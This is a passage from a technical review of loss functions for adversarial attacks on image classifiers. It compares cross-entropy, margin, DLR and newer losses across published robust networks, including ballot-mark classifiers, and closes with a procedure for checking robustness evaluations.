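| ResNet-20, Gray-C | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, Gray-C | cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | margin | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Twins, Gray-C | cross-entropy | 24.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | margin | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column would have shown that the cross-entropy attack failed even without a second loss. A budget of 255/255 covers the full range of pixel values, so the attacker can replace a filled bubble with a blank one. Any classifier that recognises both kinds must then have a true robust accuracy of zero, but the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B still scored 100% under the cross-entropy attack.

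Accuracy under the cross-entropy attack also rises in places as the budget grows. For the VGG-16 trained on Gray-C, it goes from 0% at 64/255 to 45.3% at 255/255. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so true robust accuracy cannot increase, and the rise must come from the attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

For the other six classifiers, results with the two losses never differed by more than about two points. For those in the table, much of the difference occurs at budgets that a voter would notice. Mahmood and colleagues judge perturbations unnoticeable up to 8/255 on a screen and up to 16/255 on paper. Within those limits, attacks using cross-entropy greatly overstated the robustness of only two classifiers, the ResNet-20 and the Twins network trained on Gray-C. The error for the ResNet-20 would still have been serious, since it looked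 64.7% robust at 16/255 but had no robustness.

In an election, much smaller error rates would matter too. Mahmood and colleagues describe a two-candidate race with a margin of two percentage points, in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. Under their assumptions, adversarial bubbles on every ballot would reverse the result if the machine misread only one in ten of them.

Further tests on ResNet-20 support the link between zero gradients and failed attacks. On the network trained on Gray-C, accuracy under ordinary PGD with cross-entropy was 16.6% at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255. In the earlier count, the first gradient was zero on 179 of 1,000 bubbles (17.9%). The two figures are close, so most of the surviving images are probably ones that PGD never moved.

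One FGSM result conflicts with the earlier count of zero gradients. On the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, FGSM with cross-entropy left 92.4% accuracy at 32/255, 50.0% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255, almost the same as with the margin loss. FGSM uses only the first gradient, which the count had found to be zero on all 1,000 images, so the attack should not have changed any of them. The FGSM program may have computed the gradient differently, but Mahmood and colleagues offer no explanation.

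Lee and Chandrakasan reported this problem in undefended classifiers in 2020, though this paper's authors believe they were the first to see it. The new finding is the size of the error, which reached 100 points in this paper but only about six under PGD in Lee and Chandrakasan's networks.

Mahmood and colleagues expect that commercial bubble classifiers are also likely to have zero gradients. Their experiments make this plausible for convolutional networks trained to near-perfect accuracy on two easily separated classes. But ballot bubbles are unusually easy to classify, so the proportion of these twelve classifiers that failed does not indicate how often image classifiers in general would fail.

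### The 2026 follow-up

In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the test on new classifiers. They replaced the noise swatches with more realistic difficult marks, such as ticks, crosses and the dots left by a resting pen. They ran AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy at the full pixel range on six classifiers: an SVM, a ResNet-20 and a CaiT, each trained with and without the difficult marks.

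Accuracy fell to zero on five of the six networks. On the CaiT trained with the difficult marks, it stayed at 1.7% even after extensive tuning, so the attack still missed errors that must exist. With the margin loss, accuracy fell to zero on all six, and on two VGG-16 networks for which no cross-entropy result is listed.

The error of 1.7 points is far smaller than the 2025 errors, and the pattern across architectures has changed. Cross-entropy had left the two earlier ResNet-20 networks with 64.4% and 100% accuracy at this budget, but it reduced both new ones to zero. Kamal and colleagues trained theirs with a small amount of weight decay, which would tend to limit the logit gaps. They also used different images and a different training algorithm, and they adjusted the attack's settings until accuracy reached zero wherever they could. Any of these changes could explain the improvement.

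It is also unclear whether saturation caused the failure on CaiT. Kamal and colleagues report no gradients or confidences for it, and cross-entropy had worked on both CaiT networks in 2025 at the same budget. The safest reading is that cross-entropy can miss a few errors even when the budget permits any image, for reasons that may vary between networks.

### Robustness from a high training temperature

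Ten years after defensive distillation, a similar defence appeared without the first network. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li trained image classifiers at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and attacked them at a temperature of 1. They claim that high training temperatures make networks robust to untargeted gradient attacks. Their tests used 20 steps of PGD and a Carlini and Wagner attack, both with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 were:

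| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | Carlini and Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| 30 | 95.26% | 91.09% | 43.35% |
| 100 | 95.05% | 94.29% | 37.32% |

At a temperature of 100, PGD lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. For comparison, Mahmood and colleagues cite 70.69% as the robust accuracy of a recent state-of-the-art defence on CIFAR-10. It would be remarkable if changing only the temperature in ordinary training beat that by more than 20 points.

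The study's second attack, Carlini and Wagner, left only 37.32% accuracy within the same budget. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 57% of the test images, which is gradient masking by the definition used here. A vision transformer trained at the same temperature shows a similar gap, with 97.87% accuracy under PGD and 38.26% under Carlini and Wagner.

The remaining 37% is also weak evidence of robustness. On the network trained at a temperature of 1, PGD broke every image, while the Carlini and Wagner attack left 19.19% unbroken. The Carlini and Wagner attack, as run in this study, is therefore not strong enough to give a tight bound. It is also unclear which loss that attack used, since the paper describes both attacks as based on the standard cross-entropy.

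The history of distillation suggests that attacking at a temperature of 1 attenuates the gradients, although Xuan, Yang and Li argue that it does not. A network that fits its training images at a temperature of 100 needs logits about 100 times as large as usual, and softmax receives them at full size when the temperature returns to 1.

The jump between temperatures of 10 and 30 is consistent with numerical underflow. If the typical logit gap during training is 5 after division by the temperature, the undivided gap is 50 at temperature 10 and 150 at temperature 30, on either side of the 32-bit underflow threshold of 103. Any training gap between 3.4 and 10.3 would give the same pattern. The paper includes no count of zero gradients and no attack on rescaled logits, so these figures don't confirm that underflow caused the jump.

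Their own explanation is that the gradient is poorly directed, pointing towards all the wrong classes at once. They accept that the networks have no robustness to targeted attacks. They argue that the DLR loss and FAB should not count as untargeted, since both select one wrong class to move towards. They report no results for either, or for AutoAttack.

Targeted and untargeted attacks differ in how they search for errors. If a targeted attack makes a classifier label a cat as a dog, that is also an error under the untargeted definition. Ruling out targeted attacks removes the ones most likely to find the errors that PGD missed.

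They also tried high temperatures in adversarial training, applying the temperature only to the loss on clean images. Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 42.63% at a temperature of 1 to 49.16% at 70, while clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. This gain is more believable, because the loss on perturbed images still penalises very large logits when the network is wrong. But PGD-20 was the only attack they reported for these networks, and it had overestimated robustness by at least 57 points in the main experiment.

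## Comparisons of attack losses across many models

Researchers have also run the same attack with different losses on dozens of published networks, most of them adversarially trained, which better shows how often a loss fails. On a typical network, attacks using cross-entropy leave robust accuracy 2 or 3 percentage points higher than the strongest attacks do. On a few networks the gap is far larger. The losses meant to replace cross-entropy also fail in some cases.

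### AutoAttack's mixture of losses

Croce and Hein blame unreliable evaluations on fixed step sizes, the cross-entropy loss and the use of only one kind of attack. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes
- a targeted version of FAB, also with nine wrong classes and 100 steps for each
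- the gradient-free Square Attack, with 5,000 queries

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, is PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size. The step size starts at twice the perturbation budget. In a 100-step run, APGD checks its progress eight times, first at step 22 and then at increasingly short intervals. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

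AutoAttack combines four attacks that should fail for different reasons. Confidence saturation can stop the cross-entropy attack, but the DLR loss and FAB do not depend on the logit scale. If the gradients are useless for every loss, Square Attack may still find an error because it does not use gradients. Croce and Hein tested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

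They also compared the losses on 43 networks under an $\ell_\infty$ budget. With the best fixed step size, PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. With APGD the averages were 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. However, a few broken defences can dominate such averages. In the rescaling experiments, cross-entropy did worse than the margin loss by about 38 points on the network trained with neural level sets and by about 89 points on the ResNet-110 of Pang and colleagues. If both networks are among the 43, they account for about 3 points of the 4.4-point gap between the two losses under PGD. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better. Under $\ell_2$ budgets the choice of loss made little difference.

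### The same 100 steps with each loss

Yu and colleagues provide a better view of typical networks, because they list the results one by one and gave every loss the same 100 PGD steps. The step size fell from twice the budget to zero along a cosine curve, and every run used momentum and the same random seed. For reference, they list AutoAttack results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. These are some of the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

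| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, Wide ResNet-70-16 | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| Pre-training | 57.07% | 56.27% | 57.07% | 55.12% | 55.09% | 54.92% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
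| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |

YOPO and fast adversarial training are forms of adversarial training that need less computation, and MMA training is meant to move the class boundaries away from the training images. Several of the differences that Yu and colleagues report do not match the accuracies in their results, so all the differences given here are calculated from the accuracies.

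The full CIFAR-10 list has 15 networks. Excluding the last two networks in the table, accuracy was 1.2 to 3.4 points higher under attacks using cross-entropy than under AutoAttack, with a median difference of 2.5 points. The median difference was 1.0 points for the margin loss, 1.1 for the DLR loss and 0.2 for both MIFPE and T-MIFPE.

Yu and colleagues attribute cross-entropy's errors to floating-point arithmetic. That explanation fits the level-sets network, but Yu and Xu found logit gaps in a TRADES model that were too small to cause such errors. The cross-entropy result for the TRADES network here was still 2.1 points too high, possibly because the gradient was poorly directed.

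On the level-sets network, the plain margin loss was slightly stronger than all the others, while the DLR loss still left accuracy 5 points higher than AutoAttack did. GAMA-PGD, a 2020 attack that Yu and colleagues included for comparison, left accuracy at 79.69%. It had come within half a point of AutoAttack on the 13 ordinary networks, so an attack that does well on typical networks can still do badly on an extreme one.

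The margin and DLR losses were each worse than cross-entropy on 12 of the 30 networks compared, including all five MNIST networks. The loss does not seem to have been the main problem on MNIST, since the results with different losses were within about a point of each other, but AutoAttack was up to 3.7 points lower than T-MIFPE. AutoAttack's targeted searches or its gradient-free attack may have made the difference.

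T-MIFPE has the best results overall, but not the uniform advantage that Yu and colleagues claim. It was 0.01 points worse than cross-entropy on one MNIST network, and GAMA-PGD beat it by 0.14 to 0.36 points on four of the five networks with 100 or more classes. T-MIFPE's advantage over MIFPE never exceeded 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, consistent with the small improvement the theory predicts, and MIFPE was slightly better on both ImageNet networks.

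Two of the AutoAttack figures are suspect. The 39.76% for MMA training is almost the same as the 39.77% for neural level sets, which is in the row above it in the original table. The 18.95% for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet is the same as the figure for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and is probably a copying error, because the other attacks left the ImageNet network with 25.56% to 29.30% accuracy. Both figures need checking against RobustBench. If the MMA figure is right, attacks with all six losses failed to find existing adversarial examples for more than 7% of the test images.

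### Overconfident and underconfident networks

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, provide separate evidence on MMA training and relate attack failures to measured confidence. They ran 100 steps of APGD on 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained for robustness. Fifteen of the networks had ordinary output confidence, with an average of 0.666. Two were overconfident, with an average of 0.948, and the other two had logits close to zero and never gave any class a probability above 0.51.

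| Network | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | high | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| MMA training | high | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% |
| Jin and Rinard | low | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Hypersphere embedding | low | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% | 54.48% |

The last column is for Schwinn and colleagues' own loss, Jitter, which gave the lowest accuracy on all 19 networks. On the 15 ordinary networks, accuracy was 0.1 to 4.2 points higher with cross-entropy than with Jitter, with a median difference of 2.4.

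Jitter makes three changes to cross-entropy. It divides the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplies them by 10 before softmax, so that they lie between −10 and 10. It measures the Euclidean distance between the resulting probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Finally, it adds random noise to the probabilities at each step. This changes each class's weight in the gradient, so the attack tries more of the wrong classes. Once the attack has found an error, it also looks for a smaller perturbation, which does not affect the measured accuracy.

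The Euclidean distance also avoids at least one of cross-entropy's ranking mistakes. In the background section's example, cross-entropy ranked a correctly classified point with probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) above a misclassified one with (0.45, 0.54, 0.01). The Euclidean distance is 0.73 for the correctly classified point and 0.77 for the misclassified one, because it is larger when the probability on wrong classes is concentrated in one class.

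Schwinn and colleagues added the changes one at a time on Jin and Rinard's network. Rescaling the logits lowered the robust accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%, adding the Euclidean distance lowered it to 18.13%, and adding the noise lowered it to 7.54%. The 34-point drop from rescaling is the clearest evidence among these comparisons that low confidence can make a cross-entropy attack fail on a trained network. But low confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the margin loss does not use softmax and still left a robust accuracy of 47.78%. The margin loss may have done poorly because it targets only the runner-up class. With five random starts of 200 steps each, Jitter lowered the robust accuracy to 1.03%.

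The effect of high confidence also varied between networks. On the network of Mustafa and colleagues, which has large logits, every loss without an ordinary softmax succeeded, as expected if saturation was the problem. The MMA network is also highly confident, but the margin and DLR losses did worse on it than cross-entropy. The DLR attack failed completely on the classes car and truck, while Jitter reached many more combinations of true and predicted class. With five starts of 200 steps, Jitter lowered the MMA network's accuracy to 43.62%, while the DLR loss lowered it only to 50.19%. Ordinary losses evidently miss several percentage points' worth of examples on such a network, whatever the correct AutoAttack figure is. The two papers may have tested different versions of the MMA network, since its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack was 47.69% in one and 50.13% in the other.

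Unlike the DLR loss and MIFPE, Jitter's rescaling has the weakness that adding the same constant to all logits changes its result. The constant changes the largest absolute logit, but not the prediction or the softmax probabilities. Jitter rescales the cat picture's logits of 2, 1 and 0 to 10, 5 and 0, for a confidence of 99.3%. Adding 100 to each original logit makes the rescaled logits 10, 9.90 and 9.80, and the confidence 37%. Subtracting the average logit before rescaling would prevent this.

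### More classes and stronger networks

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the ten highest-ranked RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, the top eight for CIFAR-100 and the top eleven for ImageNet. The results show how the number of classes affects each loss. The table gives the median number of points by which each 100-step attack exceeded AutoAttack.

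| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 2.90 | 4.29 | 2.33 |
| PGD, DLR | 1.05 | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| PGD, margin | 0.95 | 1.37 | 2.16 |
| PGD, probability margin | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| PGD, MIFPE | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Probability margin attack | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The margin and DLR losses get steadily worse as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, they have almost no advantage over cross-entropy, and the DLR loss is worse than cross-entropy at the median. One likely reason is that they leave out nearly all the wrong classes, and an image in a 1,000-class dataset may have many wrong classes with similar logits. MIFPE and the probability margin, which keep all the classes in the gradient, decline much less.

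The exception is an ImageNet model that combines several classifiers nonlinearly, on which MIFPE was weaker than the margin loss. The model's accuracy was 58.31% under AutoAttack, 59.79% under the margin loss, 62.53% under MIFPE and 67.55% under cross-entropy, the weakest of the four. Such a model may produce an unusual distribution of logits, but Xie and colleagues do not report its confidence.

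### Imbalanced gradients and margin decomposition

The last attack in the table follows the design of an earlier attack, margin decomposition, which was motivated by concern about imbalanced gradients. The gradient of the margin loss is the gradient of the runner-up's logit minus the gradient of the true class's logit. If one of these is much larger than the other, it determines the sign of nearly every pixel's step, and the attack hardly explores the direction of the smaller one. The step is still the best one for a very small change to the image, but it may lead to a poor maximum further away. Rescaling the logits cannot correct the imbalance, because it multiplies both terms by the same factor. Imbalanced gradients are therefore a cause of failed attacks unrelated to confidence.

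Margin decomposition first maximises only one of the margin loss's two terms, and the chosen term may change with each random restart. It then maximises the whole margin from the point it has reached. In Xie and colleagues' tests, with a single start and 100 steps in total, it lowered the accuracy of each of the 29 networks by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points more than PGD on the ordinary margin loss did. The two-stage search probably explains much of this improvement, but the step size may also have contributed, since it returns to its maximum when the second stage begins.

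### A margin between probabilities

Xie and colleagues replaced the logits in the margin with softmax probabilities. Their probability margin loss is $p_r - p_y$, where $y$ is the true class and $r$ is the most probable wrong class. Like the logit margin, it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. It seems at first to be worse than the logit margin, because a loss based on probabilities should saturate.

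Its gradient explains why it can work anyway. In terms of logit differences, it is

$$\nabla_x (p_r - p_y) = p_r(1 + p_y - p_r)\, \nabla_x (z_r - z_y) + (p_y - p_r) \sum_{j \neq y, r} p_j\, \nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

Near a class boundary, $p_y$ and $p_r$ are almost equal and the second term vanishes, so the attack concentrates on the runner-up, as it would with the margin loss. Further away, the other classes also get some weight. For the logits 1.00, 0.95 and 0.50 from the theory section, the third class gets 39% of the weight with cross-entropy, 1.2% with the probability margin and about 0.01% with MIFPE. A very low logit scale also does no harm, because it makes all the probabilities nearly equal, so again only the runner-up gets weight.

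High confidence shrinks the gradient of the probability margin, but as with cross-entropy, this alone does not stop PGD at the moderate confidence common after adversarial training. But beyond the 32-bit underflow threshold, the gradient would be zero, so we expect the probability margin to fail on the level-sets network, which Xie and colleagues did not test.

In the first comparison, the probability margin beats cross-entropy, DLR and the ordinary margin on all 29 networks. MIFPE appears only in a later table, where it beats the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks under plain PGD, typically by about half a point. The strong results of the complete probability margin attack (PMA) therefore depend heavily on its two stages.

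The recommended version of PMA has one random start and spends 25 of its 100 steps on the first stage. With the paper's numbering of the restarts, that stage always minimises $p_y$. The gradient of $-p_y$ is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_y$, so each sign step is the same as a cross-entropy step. PMA therefore starts with cross-entropy and then switches to a margin. Nobody appears to have tested whether MIFPE would do even better in the second stage.

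PMA took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. With a targeted APGD attack added, it took a quarter of AutoAttack's time and gave accuracies 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack's on all 29 networks. Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks and got accuracies up to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's for nine of them and 0.99 points below for the tenth, a mixture of classifiers. AutoAttack therefore slightly overestimates accuracy under attack, and attacks with different losses still succeed on different images.

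Cross-entropy did worse on a much larger set of web photographs. These had no class labels, so Xie and colleagues measured only whether the attack changed each network's original prediction. On one million photographs and five ImageNet networks, cross-entropy PGD left 3.6 to 11.9 percentage points more predictions unchanged than PMA did. Evaluations on the standard test images may therefore understate how much the choice of loss matters on other images.

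### Switching from cross-entropy to DLR

In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tested the order of the losses directly. APGD has a short initialisation phase, in which it computes a gradient at the starting point, followed by its main loop. Their hybrid uses cross-entropy in the first phase and the DLR loss in the second. They compared it with the opposite order and with both single losses. These are the robust accuracies of three Wide ResNet-28-10 networks after 100 steps:

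| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 70.28% | 44.06% | 37.43% |
| DLR only | 68.23% | 39.59% | 32.52% |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% | 31.44% |
| The same, with extra first steps | 67.44% | 38.94% | 31.40% |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 43.01% | 36.45% |
| Targeted DLR, several classes | 67.29% | 38.81% | 31.28% |

The hybrid beat the plain DLR attack on all 12 networks tested, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, without extra computation. On one CIFAR-10 network, the hybrid took 276 seconds, compared with 1,938 for the targeted attack.

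The improvement is surprisingly large, given that the initialisation phase provides only one gradient for a network without randomness. The way APGD tracks its best point may contribute. APGD records the point with the highest loss so far and returns to it whenever it halves its step size. Cross-entropy is always positive, while the DLR loss is never positive for a correctly classified image. If the program compares the two values directly, no correctly classified point can replace the starting point in this record. The attack would then keep returning to the starting point with smaller and smaller steps. Al-Najjar and Jelasity say that they otherwise left APGD unchanged, but not whether they reset the record when they switched losses.

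The extra first steps in the table use the targeted DLR loss with its sign reversed and the tenth most likely class as the target. Their stated purpose is to push the image away from that class. For a correctly classified image, the gradient also lowers the true class's logit and raises those of the third and fourth most likely classes, but it leaves out the second most likely class. These steps may therefore help because they let the attack explore other classes before it concentrates on one, much as Jitter's noise does.

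### Semantic segmentation

A segmentation network predicts a class for every pixel of an image, each with its own confidence, and the goal of an attack is to make as many of these predictions wrong as possible. The usual attack loss is the average cross-entropy over all pixels. Confidence matters more here than in ordinary classification, where there is only one prediction and the sign step removes the factor $1 - p_y$ from the cross-entropy gradient. In segmentation, the attack adds up the gradients of many predictions before taking the sign, so each prediction's factor determines how much it influences the step.

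Cross-entropy gives the most influence to pixels that are already misclassified and the least to those that the network still gets right with high confidence. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, correct this with a loss that multiplies each pixel's gradient by $p_y^{1-q}$, where $q$ is an adjustable number. Setting $q$ to 1 gives cross-entropy. The resulting factors are:

| Probability of the true class | $q = 1$ | $q = 0$ | $q = -2$ |
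|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0097 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |

Lower values of $q$ increase the relative influence of a confident, correct pixel by reducing the influence of pixels that are already misclassified. They do not strengthen the confident pixel's own gradient.

No single value of $q$ worked best everywhere. On one adversarially trained network for the Pascal VOC dataset, with a budget of 12/255, the attack left 52.4% of pixels correct with $q = 1$ and 31.5% with $q = -1$. With a budget of 4/255, all the values tried gave results within 1.2 points of each other. Matyasko and colleagues therefore raise $q$ from −2 to 1 during the attack, a schedule they chose using separate validation images. It gave the lowest pixel accuracy in 16 of 21 combinations of network, dataset and budget, counting ties. Cross-entropy was the weakest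 of the six attacks in nearly every case. However, another loss that ignores misclassified pixels was often within a point of the new one, so most of the gain over cross-entropy comes from ignoring those pixels.

### Step sizes, restarts and authors' own losses

A loss can look weak because it does not suit the rest of the attack. Xie and colleagues found that MIFPE was stronger with ordinary PGD than with APGD on all ten CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.05 to 1.47 points. This may be because APGD compares loss values from different steps to decide when to halve its step size. MIFPE rescales the logits at every step, so its loss values are not comparable, and a higher value does not necessarily mean that the attack is closer to causing an error.

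Small differences between losses may also be no larger than differences between laboratories. Yu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both tested the Wide ResNet-70-16 in the first table. Yu and colleagues measured 67.96% with cross-entropy and 65.96% with MIFPE, while Xie and colleagues measured 68.20% and 66.09%. Their MIFPE results differ by 0.13 points, which is more than T-MIFPE's advantage over MIFPE on nearly every network. The gap between cross-entropy and MIFPE is about two points in both papers.

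Extra computation helps some losses more than others. Schwinn and colleagues gave the DLR attack ten times as many steps, spread over five random starts, and its results improved by at most 1.1 points on 18 of the 19 networks. Restarts can weaken an attack if the total number of steps stays fixed. When Xie and colleagues divided PMA's 100 steps among five starts, the attack left accuracy 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than it did with a single start.

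Targeted attacks complicate comparisons with AutoAttack, whose targeted DLR component takes nine times as many steps as its cross-entropy component. In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's table, the targeted DLR attack beats the untargeted one by 0.8 to 1.2 points on the same networks. Some of AutoAttack's advantage over a single run therefore comes from targeting classes one at a time and would remain with a different loss.

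Every paper here that proposed a new loss or attack found that its own did best overall. The researchers chose the competitors and the settings, and Schwinn and colleagues also tuned Jitter's noise for each network on 100 images. A result is more credible when it comes from researchers promoting something else. The evidence for MIFPE is the strongest by that standard, because Xie and colleagues found it better than cross-entropy, DLR and the ordinary margin on 28 of 29 networks while arguing for their own loss. But many of these papers used the same RobustBench networks, so their results are not fully independent. Xie and colleagues also tested only networks from the top of the leaderboard, which had withstood AutoAttack unusually well. Newly proposed defences have not been selected in this way, so large errors from a poor attack loss are probably more common among them.

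## Choosing and reporting an attack loss

No attack loss was the strongest on every network in these comparisons, and an evaluator usually can't tell in advance which loss will fail on a new network. But the evaluator can measure the conditions under which losses fail and then run several losses with different weaknesses.

### A procedure

These steps are for an ordinary image classifier with a fixed perturbation budget.

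1. Record the confidence and the gap between the two largest logits on the clean test images, including the extremes as well as the average. With cross-entropy, gaps above 16.6 point to rounding errors and very small gaps to a poorly directed gradient.
2. Count the images whose input gradient is exactly zero at the first attack step. PGD cannot move these images, so their survival is no evidence of robustness. The count does not replace the first step, because rounding can distort a gradient without making it zero.
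3. Repeat the cross-entropy attack with the logits multiplied by several factors, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and read the predictions from the original logits. Any change in accuracy comes from the attack. If accuracy falls when the logits shrink, saturation is the likely problem. If it falls when they grow, as it did for GAIRAT, a poor gradient direction is more likely. Gaps in the thousands need a factor of 0.001.
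4. Run a cross-entropy attack that rescales the logits at every step, such as MIFPE, and an attack on the margin loss. MIFPE keeps every wrong class in the gradient, while the margin loss avoids softmax.
5. Run targeted versions against the most likely wrong classes. Croce and Hein compared the DLR attack with nine targets against the untargeted one with five random starts. The targeted attack left lower accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 12.48 percentage points. Some of this advantage may come from its nine runs per image instead of five.
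6. Raise the budget until it covers the full range of pixel values. Accuracy must then reach zero, and it should never rise as the budget grows. Cross-entropy attacks on some of the ballot-mark networks failed both checks.
7. Add a gradient-free attack and look at which images it breaks. Carlini and colleagues expect very few that the gradient-based attacks missed, so a larger number suggests masking. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class, so saturated confidence values cannot mislead it, but it needs many more queries.

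Gradient-free attacks can also improve the final estimate. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy at least as much as each of AutoAttack's other three components on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested.

Carlini and colleagues include several of these checks in their list of evaluation flaws, but warn against following the list blindly because a completely ineffective defence could pass every item.

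### Checking the attack itself

Software can automate some of this work. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, define six warning signs and a remedy for each:

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Replace or bypass the component that blocks it |
| Tiny random changes to the image change the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over random changes |
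| The final point is correct, but an earlier one was misclassified | Keep the earlier point |
| The best loss is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The attack fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| The attack fails even without a budget limit | Change the loss |

They look for the first two signs before running the full attack, and for the last one only if the attack still fails after the other fixes. They acknowledge that an attack that triggers no warning may still be too weak.

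The gradient check uses only ten images, which is enough to detect a failure when nearly every gradient vanishes but too few when only some do. One ballot network had zero gradients on 179 of 1,000 bubbles, and a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 14% of the time. If 5% of images had zero gradients, the sample would miss them all about 60% of the time. Checking the whole test set requires computing only one gradient per image.

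Cross-entropy and KL divergence can be higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one, so an attack that keeps only the point with the highest loss may discard a real adversarial example. Pintor and colleagues found a related fault in four widely used attack libraries, whose PGD implementations returned the last point even when an earlier one had succeeded. Checking the prediction at every step prevents both mistakes.

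They also ran APGD without a budget limit on ten images from each of six published robust networks. It failed on two to five images for five of the networks and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, but the failures prove only that APGD can get stuck, not that it misses many errors at a budget of 8/255. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search the area close to that image well.

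*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the evaluator keeps the network up to its last layer and trains a new two-class layer on top. This layer learns to separate points well inside the perturbation budget from one or more points on its edge, so each edge point becomes an adversarial example. The evaluator also matches the range of the new logits to that of the original ones, because very large or very small logits can make weak attacks fail. The attack under test should succeed on at least 95% of images and do much better than random search.

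The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. One of these attacks found an adversarial example for only 4% of images, because a programming error let the network's normalisation layers change during the attack. With the error fixed and 75 PGD steps instead of 20, it passed the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

The test can reveal saturation, but not a gradient spread over too many wrong classes, because the new layer has only one wrong class. So an attack could pass the test and still do badly on an underconfident network with 100 classes.

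### The same loss is not the same test

Using the same loss and settings for every model can make a comparison unfair, because the loss may work much better on some models than on others. Croce and Hein evaluated 25 CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255. The network with the highest accuracy under cross-entropy APGD (89.48%) had the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack (0.00%).

Smaller errors can also reverse a ranking. Another network by Pang and colleagues scored 57.07% under cross-entropy, ahead of one by Engstrom and colleagues at 51.72%. Under AutoAttack, the Pang network scored 43.48% and the Engstrom network 49.25%.

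Using the DLR loss for every model would not solve this. Pintor and colleagues attacked 100 test images for each of several defences, using APGD with both losses and an attack adapted to the defence. These are the robust accuracies for four of them:

| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 35% | 28% | 9% |
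| Detector of adversarial inputs | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The last two defences reject suspicious inputs, so an attack must also avoid rejection. The DLR attack failed to do this on the detector. For deep neural rejection, Pintor and colleagues attribute the attack's poor performance to nearly equal scores, which made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small.

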